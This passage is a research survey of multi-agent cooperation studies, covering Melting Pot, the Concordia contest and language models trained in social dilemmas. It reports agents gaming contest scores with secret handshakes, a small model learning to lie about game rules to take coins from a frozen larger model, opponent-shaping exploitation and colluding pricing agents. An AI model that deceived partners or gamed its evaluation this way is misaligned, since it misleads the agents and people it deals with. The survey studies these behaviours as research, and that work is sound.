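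With an agreed code, using the light earns 10. Without one, a guess based on the light is right half the time and earns 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would be playing with independently developed agents and should aim for a high score with them. Most models still used the light, and average scores between different models were well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that any code would be arbitrary, then turned the light on to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that the natural meaning of "on" was "dog".

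More capable models were not reliably better. Two smaller ones, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. More reasoning made some models worse, because they wrongly concluded that they shared a code with their partner, but it made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but this fell to about 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It then turned the light on for both animals, as though a copy would share its code, although it had no consistent code.

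GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. When models wrote a program for both roles, two programs often did not work together because each used a different convention.

To fix this, Hayler and colleagues give all the agents the same short text of general coordination principles, which mentions no particular game. With this text, the models consistently removed the wall and earned 5. An automatic search found texts that worked better than hand-written ones. The rules of zero-shot coordination allow this approach, since developers may agree on a general method in advance. But rival companies would have to adopt the same text, and it leads their agents to a safe choice worth 5 when a shared code would earn 10.

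## Melting Pot: scoring social behaviour across many games

An unfamiliar partner in Overcooked or Hanabi shares the agent's goal, but a stranger in a game like Cleanup may be a free rider, an aggressor or someone who cleans only if others do. A policy that works with one of them may fail with another. DeepMind built Melting Pot to test agents with many kinds of strangers across many games, using one procedure and one score. These tests revealed weaknesses that were not visible in training returns. However, in a contest to maximise the score, the winning entry was a hand-written program whose copies could recognise each other.

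### The parts of a scenario

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or the majority on the road, and the share may change from day to day. Either way, the cars have to cope with unfamiliar drivers, and traffic should still flow if every car behaves as they do.

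Melting Pot turns this problem into a test with four parts:

- The substrate is the game itself: the map, the objects, the rules and the rewards.
- The focal population is the group of agents under test. Researchers may train it on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method.
- The background population consists of agents that DeepMind trained beforehand. The focal agents do not meet them in training.
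- A scenario is a substrate in which focal agents take some of the places and background agents take the rest. Nobody learns during a scenario.

In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar background agents. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the background agents' habits. A universalisation test has no background agents and fills every place with copies of a single focal policy.

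The first version had about 85 scenarios and 21 substrates for two to sixteen players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles. Some games are purely competitive or purely cooperative, but most have mixed rewards.

Melting Pot can include so many tests because putting new co-players into an existing game creates a new test. DeepMind's designers first decide how a background agent should behave, for example that it should clean the river only if others do. They then reward it for particular events in the game, such as eating an apple or hitting another player. This makes learning easier for it than for the focal agents, which learn only from images and the game's own reward. For complicated behaviour, the designers train a network to follow several simple goals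 and write a short script that switches between them. Finally, they watch each candidate in 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

### Scoring a game of Cleanup

One Cleanup scenario puts the focal agents in the majority, with visitors who never clean. Cleanup has seven players, so suppose that five are focal agents and two are free riders. (The player split and the returns below are invented for illustration.)

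Suppose also that a researcher has trained seven agents together, and that two always clean while the other five always pick apples. This works well in training. In the scenario, the evaluation draws a policy at random from the seven for each of the five focal places, and can draw the same one twice. The chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁵, or about 19%, and in those episodes nobody cleans and nobody earns anything. This population always fails the universalisation test, because seven pickers have no apples and seven cleaners never pick any. Melting Pot is designed to favour generalists, who take on whatever work the others leave undone.

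Now suppose that the five focal agents earn 160, 120, 90, 70 and 60, and the free riders 250 each. The main measure is the focal agents' average return, which is 100. To compare games with different rewards, Leibo and colleagues rescale it:

score = (focal average − worst agent's average) / (best agent's average − worst agent's average)

The worst agent is usually one that acts at random. The best is usually an "exploiter", which DeepMind trained directly on that scenario. If these two earned 10 and 310 and the focal population earned 100, its score would be (100 − 10)/(310 − 10) = 0.3.

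The free riders' returns don't count toward the score. If the focal agents used their beams to keep the free riders out of the orchard, they might average 140 while the free riders got 50 each. The focal agents' score would rise to 0.43, although the total for all seven players would fall from 1,000 to 800.

### Training for the group's reward

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, and trained every agent for a billion steps. They trained one version of each algorithm with individual rewards and another, which they called "prosocial", with a team reward.

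The prosocial agents scored lower overall. Prosocial A3C and OPRE agents scored about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but in the test scenarios their scores were closer to random play. They had trained only with cooperators and learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Stag Hunt, for example, two players who both choose the stag get 4 each, a player who chooses it alone gets nothing, and the hare is worth 2 whatever the other player does. Choosing the stag therefore gives a higher average score only if more than half of one's partners do the same.

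The result was the opposite in Cleanup, where only the prosocial agents learned to play clearly better than random. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a good agent has to switch between selfish and prosocial behaviour depending on the situation, which neither kind of training had taught.

Selfish training looks better overall when scored by the focal agents' average return. But background agents usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents, so an evaluator who cared about the background agents would often prefer prosocial training. The main exceptions were the cooking and chemistry games, where the prosocial agents did poorly even in training, probably because of the lazy-agent problem.

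In a chemistry game where players have to keep two cycles of reactions running, OPRE agents did well in training and in most scenarios but poorly in the universalisation test, because some had specialised and relied on others to do the rest. The exploiters also failed in some games, so a score of 1 is not a true upper limit. In Cleanup and one version of Harvest, their selfishness prevented the cooperation the game needed. In a rock-paper-scissors game, the background agents were too strong for them to learn from, whereas agents in self-play faced opponents that improved at the same rate.

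### The Melting Pot contest

In 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran a contest based on the suite. The announcement on AIcrowd, the host platform, said that success would require "demonstrating true cooperative intelligence". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* lists building consensus on how to measure cooperation as one of the aims. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. However, the contest ranked entries only by the focal agents' average return.

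Entrants had to submit agents for Cleanup and three other games:

- In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players collect green items, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When two players meet, the mix of items each one carries determines its move. A player with three green items and one red counts as cooperating with weight 3/4. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 that Leibo and colleagues used, it earns 0.25 against a pure defector, who earns 3.25.
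- In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant and eat berries. Berries ripen faster when more of the field has the same colour, but players differ in which colour they prefer.
- In Territory: Rooms, nine players earn rewards from walls they have claimed. Each starts in a room of its own but can break through the walls and eliminate a neighbour for the rest of the episode.

More than 600 people took part in the contest. In the development phase, 73 teams tested their agents on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then generated 51 hidden scenarios. For ten days, 23 teams could see their scores on 12 of these and adjust their agents. For the final, each team chose up to three submissions, which played 80 episodes of every hidden scenario. The organisers rescaled the scores so that the best earlier baseline scored 1, and eight of the 23 teams beat it.

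The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training agents, and refined the rules by watching where they failed. In Territory, each agent begins by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and treats any neighbour that doesn't do the same as an outsider. It then tries to shoot the outsiders and claim their walls. In Cleanup, the agents line up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water become cleaners. The cleaners leave to eat apples if they see enough other players in the river.

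Another team also wrote rules that made its Cleanup agents form a line and divide the work. Teams that used learning had similar ideas. One trained its agents on the sum of their rewards, but added hand-written rules so that the agents could tell each other from background agents. Another thought the best strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. It found this distinction too hard to learn from images, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate.

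Trivedi and colleagues found that high focal returns often went with low returns for the background agents, especially for hand-written entries. In one recorded game of Territory, two focal agents killed the only background agent and divided the space between them. In a Cleanup scenario where the background agents clean if a focal agent starts to, the focal agents lined up to identify each other, got the background agents to start cleaning, and then only ate.

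The top two teams also owed their places to a few games and did very badly in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the winner's agents followed rules that favoured collecting red items, and the winner's estimated ability in that game was the lowest of the eight entries the organisers analysed. Its agents presumably defected against each other as well as against strangers.

### Inferring ability profiles

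An average over 51 scenarios can't distinguish an agent that reciprocates well from one that only collects apples quickly. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two with a statistical method called a measurement layout, which estimates an entry's abilities from the kinds of scenario in which its score drops.

The organisers had tagged each scenario as having or lacking each of 16 social demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these tags. They removed three that duplicated others and six more that were not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. They then averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes, fitted a separate model for each entry to 80% of these averages, and tested its predictions on the rest.

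For each entry, the model has one ability θ per demand and a "base chance" ρ for demands that are absent, all between 0 and 1. The predicted score for a scenario is a product of seven factors, one for each demand:

factor = θ for that demand if the scenario makes it, and ρ if it does not

Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. The Bayesian fitting procedure starts from a broad range of possible values for θ and ρ and narrows it to those that fit the observed scores, so every estimate comes with an uncertainty range.

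These are the estimates for three of the entries:

| Estimate | Team 1 (winner) | Team 4 | Team 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Visiting others | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Convention following | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Prosocial towards newcomers | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Time pressure | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Teaching | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
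| Forgiveness | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

For the winner, the predicted score in a scenario with none of the seven demands is 0.837⁷, or about 0.29. If the scenario demands reciprocity, one factor changes from 0.837 to 0.416 and the prediction halves to 0.14. Team 4's entry has a lower predicted score with no demands, 0.23, but the prediction is the same when the scenario demands reciprocity. Small differences in base chance matter because the model multiplies together up to seven copies of it.

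Among the entries that the model predicted reasonably well, higher-scoring ones had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones had more ability in reciprocity, convention following and behaviour towards newcomers. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries, including several trained ones as well as the hand-written winner, probably gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not require prosocial ability.

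The conclusion that teams exploited the scoring is plausible, but the profiles alone are modest evidence for it. We would also expect a high base chance from an agent that is simply good at navigating. Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, so an entry can hardly reach a high average without a high base chance, and part of the pattern therefore follows from the arithmetic. The winner's published rules and the recorded games are stronger evidence.

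The model also estimates abilities from scores and tags alone, not from observed behaviour. The winner's 0.97 for visiting others therefore means that it did well when outnumbered, which it could do by attacking its hosts. Estimates for rare demands are imprecise, and the winner's figure for teaching could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.61 to 0.93. The model ignores which game a scenario belongs to, so the winner's low reciprocity may partly reflect its weak rules for the prisoner's dilemma, if many of the scenarios with the reciprocity tag come from that game.

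Still, the models predicted held-out scores better than the entry's average did for most entries, and nearly as well as more flexible methods that provide no profile. The models performed poorly for several entries, and Tešić and colleagues interpreted only those where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

### When people optimise the measure

Hide-and-seek agents took hundreds of millions of episodes to stumble on box surfing, but entrants to the contest could see from the scoring formula that background players' returns don't count. An agent that trains only with copies of itself cannot learn this, because it never meets a background player. The organisers had expected that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and acknowledge that they had not allowed for hand-written agents.

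Hiding the final scenarios was meant to prevent overfitting, but it does not protect against a secret handshake, by which an agent recognises its own copies and can cooperate with them at everyone else's expense. This strategy generalises well to new strangers, because the agent only needs to recognise its copies.

Leibo and colleagues had already suggested the background agents' returns as a secondary measure in 2021, as a sign of how agents might affect people. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the main score leaves them out because the total of all returns in a purely competitive game is always zero, so it can't measure anything. This reason did not apply to the contest, since none of its four games is purely competitive. But scoring entries on everyone's total return would have created a different problem, because an agent that let free riders exploit it could score well.

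Trivedi and colleagues conclude that future contests should use several measures of welfare, more varied scenarios and a ranking for each game. This would make it harder to win by excluding strangers or by mastering two games out of four. Someone would still have to decide how much a stranger's return counts against an agent's own, the same choice designers face when they set a shared reward.

### Concordia: the design carried over to language models

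The next contest, held in 2024, replaced the grid worlds with text. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, the organisers compared the setting to a tabletop role-playing game. A language model acts as game master, which means that it decides what happens when a character tries to do something. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five substrates:

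- friends choose a pub;
- merchants haggle over prices;
- workers decide whether to strike;
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams with more money would have no advantage. Entrants wrote only the code around it, such as the agent's memory and how it processes observations. The organisers kept resident and visitor modes, and varied the time, place and number of players in each story. They defined in advance which strategies count as cooperative in each substrate, and changed an agent's score to the share of all players who end up cooperating. Attacking strangers should therefore bring less benefit than it did in Melting Pot. After a round with prepared background characters, the best entries played each other.

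The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible result in each scenario, and only five agents were clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. This time, the organisers had tagged each scenario's demands before anyone entered. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Ability profiles suggested that the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in being more persuasive.

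These tags have a similar weakness to the Melting Pot profiles. Every substrate except haggling is tagged with persuasion, and only the pub substrate is tagged with coordination. A low coordination score could therefore come from anything else that makes the pub story difficult. The results also come from one small model, which sometimes produced irrelevant output or lost track of its goal, so they are weak evidence about the far more capable models available now.

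Overfitting also recurred. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase than on the 14 hidden scenarios, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores may partly reflect overfitting rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate.

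## Language models trained against each other in social dilemmas

Entrants to the Concordia contest could change only the code around a fixed language model. Other researchers train the model itself further by having it play social dilemmas against another learning model. The agents in Cleanup and the repeated prisoner's dilemma started as untrained networks, whereas a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness, promises and revenge, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful. It may therefore start out cooperative, but training it on its own rewards could change that.

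### How cooperative models are before training

Language models differ in how readily they cooperate before they are trained against each other. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which three models played the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at different rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and forgave occasional defections. Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated.

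Newer models look less generous. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark with four social dilemmas, found that recent models consistently defect when they play a dilemma only once, whether or not they reason at length first. Defection gives a higher payoff in a single round, so this result is only weak evidence of how the same models would treat a partner they expect to meet again.

### Three games for two models

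Piche and colleagues built three games in which two models play ten rounds. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. This game is probably in the models' training data, so the prompt omits its name and labels the two actions A and B.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player, and both players can see all the values. They always value at least one kind of item differently. Each states how many of each kind it wants, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion:

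a player's share = quantity × own claim / (the larger of the quantity and the two claims together)

If both claim all ten hats, each gets five. If one claims ten and the other five, they get about 6.7 and 3.3.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and hidden information. The players divide ten coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends one message, in which it can say anything, and then both claim a number of coins. The game reveals the hands and claims before the next round, so a player can find out whether its partner lied.

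If the players are honest and give all the coins to whoever has the winning hand, the winner earns 100 and the other player 0. Each is equally likely to win the next hand, so each averages 50 per round. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to the winner and 5 to the loser, so each averages 27.5 per round. The player with the losing hand gains 5 by claiming coins while its partner loses 50, so in a single round it has no selfish reason to hold back.

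### Training each model on its own reward

Reinforcement learning requires an estimate of how much better or worse an action turned out than expected, called its advantage. The actor-critic methods described earlier estimate this with a critic, which has often worked poorly for language models. Piche and colleagues instead run several games with the same random draws, such as the same sequence of hands, and compare their returns. If four such games return 50, 30, 40 and 30, the first has an advantage of 50 minus the average of the other three, or about 16.7. Since all four had the same random draws, the difference comes from what the players did. Every word the model wrote in a round gets the same credit.

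The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, to maximise their own rewards in self-play. All of them ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest of the three, every model began by earning more than the reward for mutual defection but lost that advantage during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models did badly from the beginning. The prisoner's dilemma therefore provides the clearest evidence that training removed cooperation the models already had.

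The greedy policies were not especially deceitful. In Trust-and-Split, the models truthfully told each other which hand they held, then each claimed all ten coins. Lying gains nothing when both players claim everything regardless of the messages.

### Rewarding the sum

Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards, which removes the conflict of interest, earned 49.9 per round with each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum of 50. Against a greedy model, they earned 17.5 and their opponent earned 50.6. A player that claimed everything with a winning hand and nothing with a losing one would have earned 25 against the same opponent. The trained cooperators must therefore have given up coins even when they valued them more.

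The prosocial agents in Melting Pot, which had also trained only with cooperators, had the same weakness. A team reward also gives a model no reason to refuse a greedy claim when both players value the coins equally, because each coin adds the same amount to the reward whoever gets it.

### Advantage Alignment

The third approach leaves each model's reward selfish but changes how the algorithm assigns credit. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) developed it as a simpler form of opponent shaping and proved that earlier shaping methods do something similar implicitly. The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models, while Advantage Alignment needs only the two players' advantages.

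The method assumes that an opponent is more likely to choose actions with a higher return. Suppose agent B makes a move in round 4 that is good for agent A. A's action in round 5 affects the return B gets for that move. A benefits from rewarding B in round 5, because B will learn to repeat the move. If B's move was bad for A, A benefits from lowering B's return so that B learns not to repeat it.

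The update for A turns this into a credit for each round t:

credit(t) = a(t) + β · γ · b(t) · [γ · a(t−1) + γ² · a(t−2) + …]

- a(t) is A's own advantage in this round, as in ordinary training.
- b(t) is B's advantage in the same round, so it is positive if the round went better than expected for B.
- The sum in square brackets is A's recent history. It is positive if A has lately done better than expected, and the discount factor γ makes recent rounds count for more.
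- β sets how much the opponent's learning matters. At β = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training on A's own reward.

Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. This example uses those values with invented advantages. If A cooperates in round 3, A's advantage is −1 and B's is 3. If A defects, A's is 1 and B's is −3. If A's previous two advantages were both 1, the bracket is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the second part of the formula for cooperating is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.71, or about 2.3. If they were both −1, it is about −2.3.

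| A's action in round 3 | Credit after two good rounds | Credit after two bad rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 + 2.3 = 1.3 | −1 − 2.3 = −3.3 |
| Defect | 1 − 2.3 = −1.3 | 1 + 2.3 = 3.3 |

Training makes actions with positive credit more likely, so A learns to cooperate after good treatment and to defect after bad treatment. Without the second part, defecting would earn a credit of 1 in both columns.

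The formula has a loophole of its own, because when A's history is bad and A then harms B, the two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Piche and colleagues found that if β is too large, agents can raise their credit by doing badly. They therefore used the smallest β that reliably moved agents away from greedy play in each game, which was 0.5, 1 and 2 for the three games in order.

### What the trained models did

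Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, with Advantage Alignment eight times on each game, using a different random seed each time. These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Training signal | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy model | What the greedy model earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
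| Own reward with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of what cooperators earn in exchange for protection against greedy opponents. They also take some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1.

In Split No-Comm, the models earned 109.8 when playing copies of themselves, about 86% of what full cooperation would bring. That percentage somewhat overstates the effect of training, because two greedy players already earn 82.5, or about 65%. Training closed about 60% of the gap between greedy play and full cooperation. Against a greedy opponent, the models earned 82.0 and the opponent earned 86.5, whereas an unconditional cooperator would have earned 68.3 and its opponent 141.7.

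The averages combine runs with different outcomes. The models learned to cooperate in about 6 of the 8 seeds, and the rest mostly ended in greedy play. In the failed runs, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words while playing also stopped matching those computed during training. The updates got worse and the text drifted, until the models often failed to follow the required format. Some of the failures may therefore be due to unstable training as much as to the incentive to play greedily.

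Removing parts of the method, with three seeds per test, showed that different games depended on different parts. Without saved earlier copies as opponents, the models played greedily in Split No-Comm. Without comparing games that had the same random draws, they learned almost nothing in Trust-and-Split. With β at 0, every run ended in greedy play, even with the earlier copies still included as opponents. Weis and colleagues had found that varied opponents were enough to make small networks cooperate, but their opponents played random strategies, which probably vary much more than past versions of one model.

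An alternative that takes less compute is to tell an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where a player has to judge whether a claim or a message counts as defection.

### Models that learned to exploit others

Companies deploy many models whose parameters stay fixed while other agents may still be learning. Piche and colleagues simulated this by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only on its own reward, against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. After roughly 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the small model began earning more than the large one, and the gap widened.

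It did this partly by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the recorded example, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying. The results were similar across three seeds. A model trained against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, learned the same trick after about 150 steps. That experiment used only one seed because access to GPT-5 nano was slow and cost about $300 per run.

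Both victims ran with low reasoning effort, and the claim that scissors beat rock is easy to recognize as false. The experiments are good evidence that a weaker model can find a weakness in a stronger one by trial and error, but they reveal little about how a careful model would fare. The lie also depended on the victim being frozen, since a victim that learned from its losses would presumably stop believing it.

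When the researchers instead trained a new model against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, it couldn't exploit them and learned to cooperate. This held over eight seeds. Every attacker started from the same model and used ordinary reinforcement learning, so a different kind of attacker might still find a weakness.

### How far the results reach

The evidence comes from two-player games of ten rounds, played by models of modest size. When Piche and colleagues applied the same method and settings to Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the output became malformed. They did not tune the method for Olmo 3, so it may yet work, but so far they have shown success only with Qwen 2.5. The models were also sensitive to the format required for stating their actions.

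The fixed number of rounds raises the same concern as the 100-round games of Weis and colleagues. However, Piche and colleagues found no difference between training with fixed and random game lengths, which suggests that their models did not learn to exploit the last round.

Changing partners may be a bigger obstacle to cooperation. *CoopEval* found that models cooperate far less in repeated games when their co-players vary. Contracts that tie payments to outcomes worked better, as did mediators that players can let decide for them. These mechanisms change the game instead of the model, much like the payments between agents in Cleanup. Rival companies would also find it hard to use Advantage Alignment together, because it needs both players' advantages during training, though not afterwards.

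### Steering an opponent that is still learning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trains a model, called the shaper, to exploit an opponent that can learn, unlike the victims in the last experiments. The method, ShapeLLM, arranges training in trials of five games with 20 rounds each. The opponent, an independent learner, updates its parameters after every game. The shaper updates only after the whole trial, to maximise its total reward over all five games, so it learns which behaviour in the first games leads the opponent to play in its favour later. It sees the last round and a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both cooperated, but not the opponent's parameters.

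Both models were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and each action was a single letter. In the prisoner's dilemma, two independent learners settled on mutual defection and earned 1 each per round. When one of the two was a shaper, it earned 3.96 and its opponent earned 0.10. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it again.

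This is more than Press and Dyson's extortion strategies could obtain. It is also odd, because the opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. The result therefore depends on the opponent failing to learn this simple strategy, and a larger or longer-trained model might learn it. Giving a model the shaper's extra information without the slower updates did not produce the effect.

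A shaper can also steer its opponent towards cooperation if it has an incentive to. In a repeated Stag Hunt, independent learners chose the safe hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30, but with a shaper both players hunted stag and earned 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma where the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation, its opponent learned to cooperate too and earned 2.86 instead of 1. They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both rewards, but at the new equilibrium the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects, so a player with a team reward can be exploited here, as in Trust-and-Split.

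### Training models to reason together

Selfish training might be harmful only because the games contain a conflict of interest. In Park, Han and colleagues' *MAPoRL* (2025), the models share the task of answering a question correctly. Each writes an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own over several turns, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

The researchers first trained a separate network, the verifier, to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. A model's reward for an answer combines the verifier's score for that answer with the scores of everyone's later answers:

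reward = [own score now + γ · (average score of all models next turn) + γ² · (average score the turn after) + …] / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

Suppose γ is 1, one turn remains, and a model gives an unfinished answer that scores 0.4. If the models' next answers average 0.8, its reward is (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6. The model receives more than its answer's own score for an answer that was probably wrong but useful to others.

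Park and colleagues argue that the models have to learn together, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose offering a partial idea lowers a model's immediate reward by 0.2, and joint success adds 0.3 if the partner contributes too. Offering the idea is worthwhile only if the partner contributes at least two thirds of the time. A model that trains with a fixed partner that contributes less often will correctly learn to work alone.

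The main experiments used Phi-3, a model with 3.4 billion parameters. To see whether the models had learned to cooperate or had only become better at the task, the researchers trained them on one dataset and tested three of them together on another. After training on questions about logical inference, their accuracy on maths word problems rose from 67.7% in the first turn to 72.0% in the third. Untrained models started at the same level and fell to 64.0%. After training on the maths problems, the models' accuracy on the inference questions rose from 48.2% to 50.7%, while untrained models fell to 46.8%. When they worked without seeing each other's answers, the trained models were no more accurate than the untrained ones.

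The gains are modest but suggest that the models learned to use other answers. Fine-tuning the model to imitate successful discussions lowered third-turn accuracy by about 11 percentage points, so reinforcement learning seems to have mattered. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may already be able to correct each other. Because the reward comes from the verifier, a model could in principle learn to write incorrect answers that the verifier scores highly. Park and colleagues reduced this risk by training the verifier and the models on separate questions, and they measured success against the true answers.

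In games with more players, a model's influence on others also depends on what it is rewarded for. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) studied games such as Avalon, where some players hide their roles and try to sabotage the rest. After training, models became particularly good at inferring hidden roles and predicting what others would do. They learned to sway other players' votes in separate tests that explicitly rewarded this.

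### One cooperative model in an untrained group

Training every model in a group is impossible when the models belong to different owners. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore asked in *You Only Align Once* whether one cooperative model, which they call a seed, can change the behaviour of untrained models by talking to them.

The study used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of each team take turns arguing for cooperating or defecting, then decide by majority vote. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 6 and the other gains 6. Some late rounds count for up to ten times as much, which increases the temptation to defect.

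The seed learned by imitation rather than from rewards. The researchers instructed a larger model, Kimi-K2, to argue for cooperation in 10,000 games, selected the rounds with principled arguments, and trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 to imitate them. On stories not used in training, one seed among four copies of Qwen3 without this training raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. With five seeds, the rate was 95.6%.

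Only teams with one or two seeds provide evidence of persuasion, because three seeds can win any vote without convincing anyone. Even with one seed, part of the gain may have another cause, because a model trained on general reasoning examples, with nothing about cooperation, raised the cooperation rate from 25% to 41% when it joined an untrained team. Adding more such models did not raise it further. The effect also varied with the story. In teams of five, one seed raised cooperation only from 32% to 36% in a trade war but from 38% to 80% in a dispute over computing resources.

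To test whether the arguments mattered, Hsing and colleagues limited the seeds to announcing their vote. Cooperation with one seed fell to 38%, as expected if the arguments had been persuading teammates. But teams with three or four such seeds cooperated in only half of the rounds, although the seeds had enough votes to decide the outcome alone. The restriction therefore seems to have changed more than what teammates heard, so the test does not cleanly isolate the effect of the arguments.

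Cooperation continued after untrained models replaced three seeds, though the rate fell from 100% to 82.5%. The new team could still see the outcome of the previous round and may simply have continued a pattern that was working.

Trained models placed among untrained ones, called seeds, raised cooperation in larger groups when everyone could hear them. In teams of 10 or 15, making a fifth of the members seeds brought cooperation to 98% or more in two stories. Seeds helped much less when models met in pairs. In Sugarscape, a simulation where 100 agents trade sugar and spice to survive, a population of only trained models completed 91.5% of its trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained ones, so the trained behaviour carried over to a new game. But it spread little to untrained agents in mixed populations. They completed about 35% of their trades with each other when there were no seeds and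 38% when half the population were seeds, although the difference was much larger late in the simulation.

A good prompt can do as much as a seed. *Alignment Propagation*, an earlier abstract by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, reported that seeds did better than a prompted Gemini 3 Pro. In the later experiments, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the seed when prompted to promote cooperation. The seed's advantage is that it lets a small open model promote cooperation.

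The seed contains no threat of retaliation, which is a weakness. When choosing the training examples, the researchers removed every argument for retaliation and kept those for cooperating whatever the other team did. This makes the seed similar to the models trained on the sum of rewards, and a team that follows its advice against a determined defector loses 6 points a round. Hsing and colleagues measure success by the two teams' total payoff, which is 0 in such a round, so their measure doesn't show which team lost.

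Persuasion can also reduce cooperation. The researchers trained an uncooperative seed in the same way, but with arguments for defecting, and placed it among untrained Llama models. Cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

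## Cogs vs Clips and simulated markets: is cooperation among agents alignment?

Hsing and colleagues counted their seed a success because it raised the combined payoff of two teams. Nobody outside the game had a stake in it, but in most real settings, cooperation among agents may help or harm other people. Softmax, a research company, holds that agents can learn to share goals with each other first and with people later. Economists have trained pricing agents that learned to keep prices high together, at customers' expense, without being instructed to.

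### Organic alignment

Emmett Shear, who co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch and ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, leads Softmax, a company that calls its idea organic alignment. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines this as individuals who depend on each other taking on a shared goal, the flourishing of their group. The main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different work but both serve the organism.

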